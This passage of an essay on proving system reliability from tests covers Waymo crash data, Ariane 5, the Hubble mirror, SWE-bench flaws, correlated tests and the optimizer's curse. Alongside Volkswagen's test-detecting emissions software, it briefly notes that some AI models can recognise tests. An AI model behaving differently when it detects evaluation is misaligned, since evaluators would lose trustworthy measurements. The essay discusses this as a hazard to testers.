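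The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. *Data*, an article about Waymo's service in Phoenix, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another driver. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts, and with one death the same claim requires about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone.

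The evidence is much stronger for crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these than human drivers would have had on the same streets, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Even allowing for luck, a count of 3 would put the underlying average at no more than 7.8 with 95% confidence, which is still 87% below the human figure. There were also 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

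The company calculated those figures itself from crash reports that it must file with the federal government. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, did a separate study of about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's main result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic adds that the injury crash rate was 81% lower, though in Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

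Injuries fell by more than crashes did, and serious injuries by more still, so Waymo's crashes have been milder than those of human drivers. The million miles of crash counts that Bishop suggested would therefore have understated the benefit. This might not hold for another company, whose cars might crash less often but at higher speed.

Some objections to the comparison are weaker than they sound. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics object to comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and think the result mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. But Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, still under peer review, in which it had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. Another objection is that an empty taxi has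 no one inside to injure, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). But crashes in which an airbag went off, which don't depend on who is in the taxi, fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

A stronger objection is that the 271 million miles were driven by many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because each version alone would have too little data, and it points out that studies of emergency braking do the same. Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's effect on road safety so far. But if we follow Littlewood's advice to treat repaired software as new, we can judge the current version only by the miles driven since the last change. A version in use for three months would have driven about 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 11 serious crashes.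 That is enough data to detect a large improvement in serious injuries, but not in deaths.

Waymo also had to put driverless cars on the road before it could collect any of these miles. It calls the record a "retrospective validation" and decides whether each version is ready by other means. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded in 2016 that developers would need other kinds of evidence, and that even with that evidence, some uncertainty would remain when the public started using the cars.

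### A good development process

The most common substitute for test results is evidence that the developers worked carefully. The 1992 guidelines for aircraft software, which Littlewood quotes, set out procedures for developers to follow. They contain no numerical requirement because none of the methods examined for estimating the probability of remaining errors could be trusted at the level required. Readers have to assume that following the procedures is enough to keep the failure rate to one in a billion hours.

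Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary, but says there is no evidence that it is sufficient. Few people have measured how reliable software from a given process turns out to be. Even such measurements would give only the average, and a new program might be much worse.

Leaving the number out can also lead engineers to work on the wrong part of a system. In Ashmore's example, a system fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails once in 100,000 times and the backup once in 100. He says it is common to give the program an implausibly low failure rate, such as 1 in 10^31. C then appears to cause nearly all the failures, so the engineers try to improve C. But if they can justify only 1 in 100 for the program, the program and its backup fail together once in 10,000 times, ten times as often as C.

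### Independently written versions

Engineers make hardware more reliable by duplicating it. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions from one specification and build a system that uses the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about 1 in 93 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

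Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that versions of a program fail independently in 1986. As Butler and Finelli describe the experiment, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs and failed on an average of 0.07% of them. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers later got the same result.

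Littlewood gives two explanations. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so even teams with nothing in common will fail on the same ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

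The maker of a particular system cannot practically test whether its own versions are independent. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, but fail together once in 10 million. A tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If the tester inferred from that record that the versions were independent, the system would look over 300 times as reliable as it is. Experiments do show that several versions are usually better than one, but measuring the improvement in a given case would require the tests that the extra versions were meant to replace.

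### Formal proof

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would remove the need for probabilities, at least for programming mistakes. Littlewood raises three difficulties. Proofs can contain errors, whether people or software produce them, and a wrong proof gives no information about how often the program fails. Proof methods also work only for programs of limited size and complexity, though they have improved since he wrote in 2000. Finally, the specification may not capture what the engineers needed, so a program can meet it and still fail.

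Proof is therefore most convincing for small, simple designs.

### Design margins

A design margin is strength beyond the expected load. It works well when failure depends on a quantity that engineers can measure, such as the current through a kettle switch. Suppose the maker chooses contacts that can carry the average current plus five standard deviations. If currents follow the normal distribution, only about one boil in 3.5 million will exceed the limit, and the maker has achieved this by measuring only ordinary currents.

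But the figure depends on the shape of the distribution far from the average, where the maker has no measurements. If the maker knows only the average and the standard deviation, the chance of overload could be as high as 1 in 26. The margin is still worth having, because it makes overload rarer whatever the distribution. But the maker can't derive a trustworthy figure of one in several million from it, for much the same reason that nobody can derive one from the line through A1's bugs.

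Software rarely has this kind of margin. A bridge that is slightly too weak will usually hold under slightly less traffic, but a program with one wrong symbol can work on one input and fail completely on the next.

### Expert judgement

Experts usually decide informally how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Littlewood thinks they can do this very well, and cites civil aircraft, whose safety records have borne out the claims made before they entered service. But he also mentions the failure of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were no less competent, and a study that found physicists overconfident in their judgements.

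A few successes and failures don't tell us how often such experts are right. Weather forecasters can improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. An engineer who claims one failure in a billion hours will probably never find out if the true figure was one in ten million. Experience with less reliable systems is only a partial guide. Butler and Finelli see little reason to think a method that is accurate for those systems will still be accurate at one failure in a billion hours.

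### A complex system with a simple backup

Littlewood describes one design for which a very strong claim may be possible. It pairs a complicated primary system with a much simpler backup that takes over if the primary fails. At Sizewell B the primary protection system has 100,000 lines of code, and the backup is hard-wired.

The primary is too complex for anyone to believe that it is perfect, but testing can establish a modest failure probability for it. The backup may be simple enough for a proof, which would justify a high probability that it has no design faults at all. If it has none, the whole system is safe from design failures. If it does have one, Littlewood assumes the worst, that the backup fails every time the primary does. Then

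P(system fails) = P(primary fails, given an imperfect backup) × P(backup is imperfect).

Suppose the primary fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is imperfect. If the two are independent, the system's failure probability is

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Demonstrating that figure directly, at 99% confidence, would take about 4.6 million demands without a failure.

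This assumption of independence is more plausible than the one that Knight and Leveson refuted. Two programs tend to fail together because some demands are hard for both, but the difficulty of a demand can't affect whether a backup contains a design fault.

The two could still be linked through their designers. If both teams worked from a specification that left out some type of accident, the backup would be imperfect and the primary would be less reliable than usual. Suppose the primary fails on 1 demand in 1,000 whenever the backup is imperfect. The system's failure probability is then 1 in 100,000, ten times the earlier figure. At worst, the primary would fail only when the backup was also imperfect. The system's failure probability would then be 1 in 10,000, the same as without the backup. So the designers should focus on keeping the two specifications independent, and someone should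 check both against the accidents that could really happen.

### What the assessors accepted at Sizewell B

The assessors of the primary system at Sizewell B had records of how the developers had produced the software, results from extensive testing, and a static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. According to Littlewood, the static analysis was the largest of its type that anyone had attempted, but it could not be applied to some of the more complex code. The mix of demands in the tests did not represent real operation, so the assessors could not calculate a failure probability from the results.

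They also had no good way to combine the three. When a program has already passed thousands of tests, a static analysis that finds no problems should add to our trust only to the extent that it could have caught faults the tests missed, and nobody had measured that. They settled for 1 failure in 1,000 demands instead of 1 in 10,000. The statistical test on 46,000 demands came only after the system had its licence.

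Butler and Finelli thought that when testing can't reach a target, the only options were to lower the target or to stop trying to demonstrate it by experiment, and they liked neither. At Sizewell the assessors lowered the target, which was defensible because the plant turned out not to need the stricter one. Still, it is better to work out what a plant needs before learning what the evidence can support, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the lower target is enough.

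### Safety cases

A safety case puts all this evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim, for example that a reactor is acceptably safe to operate at a given site. The writers divide this into smaller claims, such as that the protection system will shut the reactor down when needed, and that it will fail to do so on at most 1 demand in 1,000. They keep dividing until each claim is small enough to support with a test, a proof, a record or an expert's opinion, and they explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Waymo's safety case describes its driving system, the methods and measures used to validate it, and the results. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too.

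The main benefit is that readers can see where the argument depends on judgement. In the backup example, a bare figure of one in a million hides the assumption of independence. Anyone writing a safety case would have to state that assumption and defend it, and a critic could then attack it.

The usual criticism is that a safety case can become advocacy. Its writers normally work for the company seeking approval, and their job is to argue that the system is safe, so they tend to look for favourable evidence and stop when they have enough. Butler and Finelli noticed a similar pressure on engineers. So many systems had to meet extremely strict targets that engineers had a strong incentive to create models that could produce the required number, and an unjustified assumption of independence was an easy way to get it. Infobae reports a related complaint from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at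 Carnegie Mellon University, that dashboards of overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down rare cases and minor incidents.

This criticism applies more to how people write and review safety cases than to the format, since a company that wants approval will select its evidence in any format. One remedy is to pay someone else, with access to the same records, to argue that the system is unsafe. Another is for the writers to state in advance which results would make them withdraw a claim. A reviewer must also be free to reject part of the argument, as the Sizewell assessors did when they refused to accept the figure of 1 in 10,000.

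## Whether the tests resemble real use

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the operational profile. Three hundred boils without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure probability, but only for boils like those 300.

Take a switch that cuts the power when steam reaches it. It fails on 1% of boils with the lid shut and on 50% with the lid open, because most of the steam escapes. The tester leaves the lid open on one boil in 1,000, and people at home do so on one in 20. The failure probability is then

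in the tests: 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 1.05%

in use: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.45%.

The switch fails more than three times as often at home as in the tests. Open lids cause about 5% of test failures and 72% of failures at home, so a maker who studied only the test failures would try to fix the wrong problem. A longer test doesn't help. After 100,000 boils, the tester could be 95% confident that the failure rate was between about 0.99% and 1.11%, which would still be too low for home use.

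Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's operating records leave out maintenance sessions, and the engineer who wants to reuse the software may not know that the mode exists. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software stops doing its job, even though the new inputs match the old ones in every other respect.

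Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out most inferences from past use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. Each session, from start-up to shut-down, has a long sequence of inputs that will almost certainly never recur, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone could show that future use will match past use.

Tests often don't have to match real use exactly. If a share d of real use falls outside what the tests covered, the failure probability in real use can exceed the tested one by at most d, even if the design always fails there. A mismatch of 1 in 1,000 hardly matters when the target is 1 in 100, but it is ten times a target of 1 in 10,000. The maintenance mode shows that d can be larger than it looks, because one unlucky input can spoil every input after it.

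### Ariane 5: new conditions of use

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to navigation software reused from Ariane 4, where it had never failed this way.

Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's movements. Both ran a routine that aligns the unit before lift-off and has no purpose afterwards. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds of flight so they could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the Board presumes the engineers kept the routine running because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

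One number in the routine grew with the rocket's horizontal velocity, which built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. The number became too large for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, because the designers had in mind random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. But the backup ran the same software, and it failed a fraction of a second before the active unit did. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

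The programmers had considered this type of error. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. They were right about this variable on Ariane 4, so more Ariane 4 flights would never have revealed the fault.

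Suitable tests could have found the fault. The supplier tested the units rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 required, but nobody tested them on Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. In the simulations of whole flights, software models replaced the real units. The project team had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified.

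The Board accepts that the reasons for this change were technically valid, but says that relying on the earlier tests and on use in Ariane 4 carried a definite risk. After the accident, a simulation with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The European Space Agency acknowledges in its summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), that the tests "were not sufficiently representative".

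### The Hubble mirror: a faulty instrument

A test can also cover the right conditions but measure them wrongly. After the Hubble Space Telescope launched in April 1990, astronomers found they could not focus it properly. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the maker, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the main mirror very precisely but into the wrong shape.

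The company had checked the mirror against an optical template produced by a reflective null corrector. This device's two small mirrors and lens had to be spaced correctly to a hundredth of a millimetre, but the lens was 1.3 mm out of place, so the template was wrong. The finished mirror matched the template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, which was better than the contract required, but its true error was about 0.4 of a wavelength, ten times the tolerance. Repeating the measurement with the same device would not have revealed the error.

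Two other devices did show the error. One imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror and was used to align the main device. The other was an older type of null corrector, made only of lenses, which the company used for a different measurement. The company's staff attributed both readings to flaws in those devices. Lew Allen, the investigation's chairman, said that senior people at the company dismissed the data (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

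They had some reason to trust the main device more, because they had designed it to be more precise than the lens-only type. But suppose there was only a 1% chance that the main device was wrong, and a 10% chance for each of the others, independently. Once the other two disagree with it, the two explanations have these weights:

- main device wrong, others right: 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081
- main device right, both others wrong: 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099.

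The trusted device already has a 45% chance of being the faulty one. If two faulty devices would show the same error only one time in ten, a matching pair of readings raises that chance to 89%. The investigators later found that the lens-only device was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength. That may have been too coarse to certify the mirror, but the error the device had shown was twenty times larger.

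The company made a similar mistake about testing the assembled telescope. A full test at the required accuracy would have cost about as much as the whole optical assembly, and people believed a less accurate one would be pointless. But the investigators say a much cheaper test could have caught an error this large. NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a spare mirror, which Kodak checked with two null correctors of different designs. The investigators had every reason to believe the spare was the right shape.

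Ladkin and Littlewood say the formulas apply to clean runs only if the detector catches every failure. If a detector misses a random half of all failures, a clean run of n tests provides only about as much evidence as n/2 clean tests with a perfect detector. If it always misses one type of failure, as Perkin-Elmer's device did, no number of tests can rule that type out.

### Volkswagen: a design that detected the test

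American regulators test a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation to Volkswagen described software in the company's diesel cars that detected this test. The software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official procedure, it ran the emission controls fully. At other times it switched to what the company called the "road calibration", which made the controls less effective, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

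More laboratory tests would have kept producing clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars that December. Regulators then tested the recalled cars and found that the repair had achieved little. According to the notice, the company admitted what it had done only when regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

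Volkswagen deliberately designed diesel cars to behave differently under test, but a design can also do this without anyone intending it, and some AI models can recognise tests. Testers can best protect themselves by removing whatever distinguishes the test from ordinary use, or by measuring during ordinary use, as West Virginia University did when it measured the cars' emissions on the road.

### SWE-bench Verified: a faulty test

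SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An AI model writes a fix for each, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software developers screened the problems for unfair tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of an AI coding benchmark and concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

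The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because flawed tests are likely to be concentrated among the problems that models often fail. But it still means that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only 84%. To score higher, it would have to pass some of the flawed tests, either by luck or because it had seen the original fix in training.

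Flawed tests lower the scores, and exposure to the answers in training raises them. (Reporting only the best of several attempts would raise them further.) Correcting a model's score requires knowing how large each of these errors is for that model. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, since a model may be ahead because it remembers more of the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

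### Why correlated tests count for less

Tests that match real use can still provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose the maker boils a kettle ten times in each of five kitchens, and whether the switch works depends entirely on the kitchen. The other nine boils in each kitchen only repeat the result of the first, so the maker has five independent results instead of 50. With no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 45%, compared with 5.8% for 50 independent results.

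Software failures are often correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that the inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, so a system that meets one of them tends to meet several. A first failure can also corrupt a program's memory and cause more failures. Protection software avoids this if it returns to the same initial state after every demand, but engineers have to check that it does. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, to help generate random numbers, so even a restart doesn't guarantee the same initial state.

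Salako and Zhao use a model with two numbers. One is x, the overall failure probability, and the other is λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ = x, the tests are independent. The chance of passing n tests in a row is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

For a bad switch, which fails on 1% of boils, this gives:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing 50 boils | Chance of passing 500 boils |
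|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 77.2% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 94.2% | 59.8% |
| 100% | 99% | 99% |

In this model, n clean tests count as roughly n × (1 − λ) independent tests. When λ is 90%, a bad switch is about as likely to pass 500 boils as 50 independent ones. When λ is 100%, every test gives the same result as the first.

### When more testing is futile

An assessor rarely knows λ, but may suspect that the tests are correlated. Salako and Zhao show that even a small suspicion can greatly weaken a claim. In one of their examples, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests were independent, the worst-case 99% limit on the failure probability is 0.000047. If the assessor sees a 0.35% chance that the tests were positively correlated, meaning that failures cluster and so do successes, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times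 as high.

The jump is so large because clean results can't reduce this suspicion. If software fails 10% of the time and its tests are perfectly correlated, there is a 90% chance that all of them pass, however many there are. The assessor's favourable belief is that the software fails at most once in 100,000 tests, and at exactly that rate it would have only a 37% chance of passing all 100,000. So as clean results accumulate, the suspicion becomes more probable relative to the favourable belief. By the end, its probability has grown from 0.35% to 1%, the most doubt that a 99% claim allows.

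Eventually, further clean tests can reduce confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao's earlier paper, proves this for an assessor who starts with a full, continuous prior, and their later work extends it to assessors who can defend only a few beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails less than once in 10,000. With a 5% chance of positive correlation, their formula gives the following worst-case confidence in the claim:

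| Clean tests | Certain of independence | 5% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 84.6% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84.7% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 42.8% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% |

Software that fails once in 100,000 demands would be very unlikely to pass a million tests without a failure. The assessor therefore begins to suspect that the tests were all easy or that the checking program could not recognise a failure.

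The suspicion is reasonable, but the final figure of 0.07% comes from the worst-case method, which treats good software as failing exactly once in 100,000 demands, although the assessor's belief allows it to be much better. If the assessor can instead defend a 70% chance that the software has no faults, clean tests never reduce confidence. With the same 5% suspicion, confidence rises towards a limit of 93.3%. To go beyond that, the assessor needs evidence that the tests were sound.

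Under Salako and Zhao's worst-case method, the starting beliefs can make a test futile in several ways:

- No failures occur, and the assessor can't rule out positive correlation or give any probability to fault-free software. Confidence eventually falls towards zero.
- No failures occur, but the chance of positive correlation is at least as large as the whole chance that the software has faults. For an assessor who is 70% sure of fault-free software, that means 30%. Confidence then stays at about 70% however long the test runs.
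- A few isolated failures occur, and the assessor had thought positive correlation at least as likely as software that met its engineering goal. Confidence is zero, and later successes can't restore it.
- Some failures occur one after another, and the assessor had thought negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, at least as likely as software that met its goal. Confidence is again zero.

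Outside these cases, a few failures can help, because they show that the tests can detect a failure and that the results aren't perfectly correlated. A long run without failures afterwards can then bring confidence close to certainty.

### Checks on the tests

The most direct way to match real use is to draw test inputs from records of it. The kettle maker could log how people use an existing model, then choose boils at random from the log. If lid-open boils are rare but dangerous, the maker can test more efficiently by including them deliberately and then weighting the results by how often each kind of boil happens. For example, 500 boils with the lid shut and 500 with it open should give failure rates of about 1% and 50%. If people leave the lid open on 5% of boils, the weighted failure rate is 3.45%. If a survey later finds that the share is 10%, the maker can recalculate the rate as 5.9%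 without more testing.

Records describe past use, but a new design may change how people behave or reach different customers. Ariane 4's records could not have shown Ariane 5's trajectory, but engineers had predictions of it. The Inquiry Board recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible before every mission.

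A second instrument is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's likely errors. Two null correctors built with the same wrongly set measuring tool would have given the same wrong result. The second instrument can be cheaper and less precise, as long as it can detect an error large enough to matter. It's best to decide before measuring how large a disagreement will stop the work. NASA's investigators list cost and schedule pressure among the reasons qualified reviewers never saw all the test data.

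Testers can check how well a test finds faults by planting known ones. If they build 20 kettles with switches they know to be defective and the test catches only 15, it misses about a quarter of such defects. This result doesn't show how well the test catches defects that nobody thought to plant.

Stress tests can reveal dependencies that ordinary use would take years to expose. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developer had assured the assessors that the software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Stress tests are most useful when they target the design's assumptions. Ariane 5's navigation units passed severe environmental tests but failed because of a wrong assumption about velocity. Because stress tests are deliberately unlike normal use, testers should not count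 them in a failure-free run or use their failure rate to forecast failures in normal use.

Finally, makers can compare their past predictions with what happened. If the kettle maker had predicted a failure rate of 1.05% from its tests, it should expect 10 or 11 failures in the first 1,000 boils at home. At the true rate it would see about 34, far too many to be chance, so it would know something was wrong with the tests. If several of its products failed about three times as often at home as in the laboratory, it could apply the same correction to its prediction for the next one. This works only when failures are common enough to count and customers report them.

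## How picking the best design and checking early distort the evidence

Even tests that match real use can mislead a maker choosing between designs. Each design's score depends on both its quality and luck, so the design with the highest score tends to have been lucky. A tester who watches the results come in and stops when they look good also tends to end up with a lucky score.

### The best score is usually too high

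Suppose the kettle maker has ten switch designs that all last 10,000 boils on average. The maker tests a few samples of each, so the measured lifetimes scatter around 10,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. These errors tend to cancel out across all ten designs, but the maker picks the design with the highest result. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen design will score about 11,540 even though it lasts 10,000 boils on average.

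Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Choosing the highest score produces it even when every measurement is unbiased and nobody is optimistic or dishonest. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) calculate that the winner's score is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two equal options, 1.03 with four and 1.74 with fifteen. With thirty options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

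The error is smaller when the designs really differ, because the winner is then more likely to have won on quality. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were equally spaced. With a gap of one standard deviation of the noise, the best option won 73% of the time, and the winner's score was on average 0.54 standard deviations too high. With a gap of two, the figures were 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave the two errors as 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

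Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the choice may still be a good one. If the maker has to pick one of the ten switches and has measured them all equally well, the top scorer is the best bet. The problem arises when the maker also uses that score to decide whether to sell the switch at all. Suppose a switch is worth selling only if it lasts 11,000 boils. None of the ten does, but there is an 82% chance that at least one scores that high.

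Vilkkumaa and Liesiö looked for the effect in 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion, and the final payments were $2.77 billion higher. To separate selection from a general tendency to bid too low, they used 131 projects with only one bid, where selection can't have had any effect. They attribute about 67% of the overrun to selection and 24% to bids that were too low in general, though the second figure could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. They assume that contractors underbid by the same proportion whether or not they have rivals. If contractors bid low to beat rivals and recover the money through later changes to the contract, some of that 67% comes from deliberate underbidding rather than from selecting bids that were low by chance.

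### Shrinking the score towards the average

The usual correction moves each score towards what the maker would have expected before the test. Write m for the average lifetime of designs like these, D for the standard deviation of their true lifetimes, and E for the standard deviation of the measurement error. If both follow the normal distribution, the best estimate of a design's lifetime is

m + D² / (D² + E²) × (score − m).

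The fraction is the shrinkage factor. When the measurements are very precise, it is close to 1 and the score barely changes. When the noise is much larger than the differences between designs, it is close to 0, and the best estimate is near the average whatever the score. Here are the results for ten designs with m = 10,000 and E = 1,000:

| Standard deviation of true lifetimes (D) | Shrinkage factor | Winner's average score | Winner's average true lifetime |
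|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11,540 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 11,720 | 10,340 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 12,180 | 11,090 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 13,440 | 12,750 |

Shrinkage can also change which design looks best. Suppose D is 1,000, and the maker has tested one design on many samples (E = 300) and another on very few (E = 1,500). The well-tested design scores 11,000 and the other 11,800. After shrinkage, the estimates are about 10,920 and 10,550, so the maker should prefer the design with the lower score. Gelman's reassurance about the choice therefore doesn't apply when the maker has measured the designs with very different precision.

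The estimate after shrinkage is the posterior average. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest posterior average will not be disappointed on average, whatever the shape of the distributions. So the kettle maker's 90% for a switch that survived 50 boils needs no further correction, even if the maker picked that switch from ten candidates, because the 85% prior already accounts for bad switches that pass by luck.

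All this depends on having the right prior. Records of earlier designs are the best source, but the maker can also estimate D from the ten scores. Their variance should be about D² + E². If their standard deviation is 1,118 and E is 1,000, then D² is about 250,000 and D is about 500. With only ten scores, this estimate is very rough.

Companies that run many experiments have much more data to estimate it from. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for Meta's A/B tests of its online products. Meta launches the versions that test well, so their measured benefits tend to be too large. The method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues report less bias than with existing methods, even when the assumptions behind the prior were substantially wrong, though they all work at Meta and ran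 the comparison themselves.

### Testing the winner again

A maker who doesn't trust any prior can test the winning design again on new samples. The luck that helped it win won't carry over, so if all ten designs are equal, the new score will be 10,000 on average. Retesting one design costs a tenth as much as testing all ten.

The maker has to rely on the new score alone, though, because averaging it with the old one would keep half the error, or 770 boils. If the maker retests the top three designs and again picks the highest scorer, the new score will also be too high, by about 850 boils if the three are equally good.

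Some makers only need to know which design is better, while others also need to promise customers how long it will last. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, shows that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to identify the best option or to estimate its effect. Methods for identifying the best option don't necessarily give an accurate estimate of its effect, which someone who has to justify launching it needs.

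### Tuning against the same tests

A team that keeps adjusting one design is also choosing among many versions. Suppose a program handles 80% of real inputs correctly, and its programmers test every version on the same 100 inputs. They try ten changes that alter which inputs the program gets wrong, but not its overall success rate. If they keep the version with the highest score, it will pass about 86 of the 100 tests. After a hundred such changes, the top scorer will pass about 89, but it will still fail on one real input in five.

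In practice the score rises more slowly than this, because a small change leaves most of the program's answers unchanged. Some changes are also real improvements, but nobody can tell from the rising score how much of the rise is real. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) links the optimizer's curse to overfitting, where a model does well on the data used to build it and worse on new data.

*SAGE* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises the instructions given to a language model and promotes the versions that score best. It shrinks the gain from each promotion toward the average. Because measurement noise was larger than the true differences between versions, the shrinkage factor was below one half, and each gain moved more than halfway to the average.

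The standard protection is to set some tests aside and run them only once, after the tuning has finished. This works only if the team accepts the result. If the programmers make more changes after a poor score and run the reserved tests again, those tests have become part of the tuning. The team then needs new tests, or at least a record of how many versions it has tried, so that others can judge how much of the best score might be due to luck.

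### Checking the results early

Checking a test while it is still running lets the tester stop when the result looks best. Suppose a maker tests whether a new heating element boils water faster than the old one, when in fact they are equally fast. The maker will announce a difference if chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one less than 5% of the time. With one check at the end, the risk of a false positive is 5%.

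If the maker checks five times, after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first gap that passes the 5% test, the false positive rate rises to about 14%. It would be 23% if the five checks were independent, but each one includes all the data from the checks before it, so their results often agree.

Each additional check raises the chance of a false positive. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* puts that chance at nearly 20% for ten checks. In an example in Evan Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, checking after every observation gives a false positive 26.1% of the time. If the test has no planned end, a tester who keeps checking is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually.

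The measured effect is also too large, for the same reason that the winner of ten designs scores too high. A drug trial that can stop early for success tends to stop when the data happen to be extreme. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline for drug companies, warns about this and adds that such trials may provide less information about safety. By the rule of three, stopping after 300 patients instead of 900 triples the lowest side-effect rate that a trial can rule out.

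### Wald's sequential test

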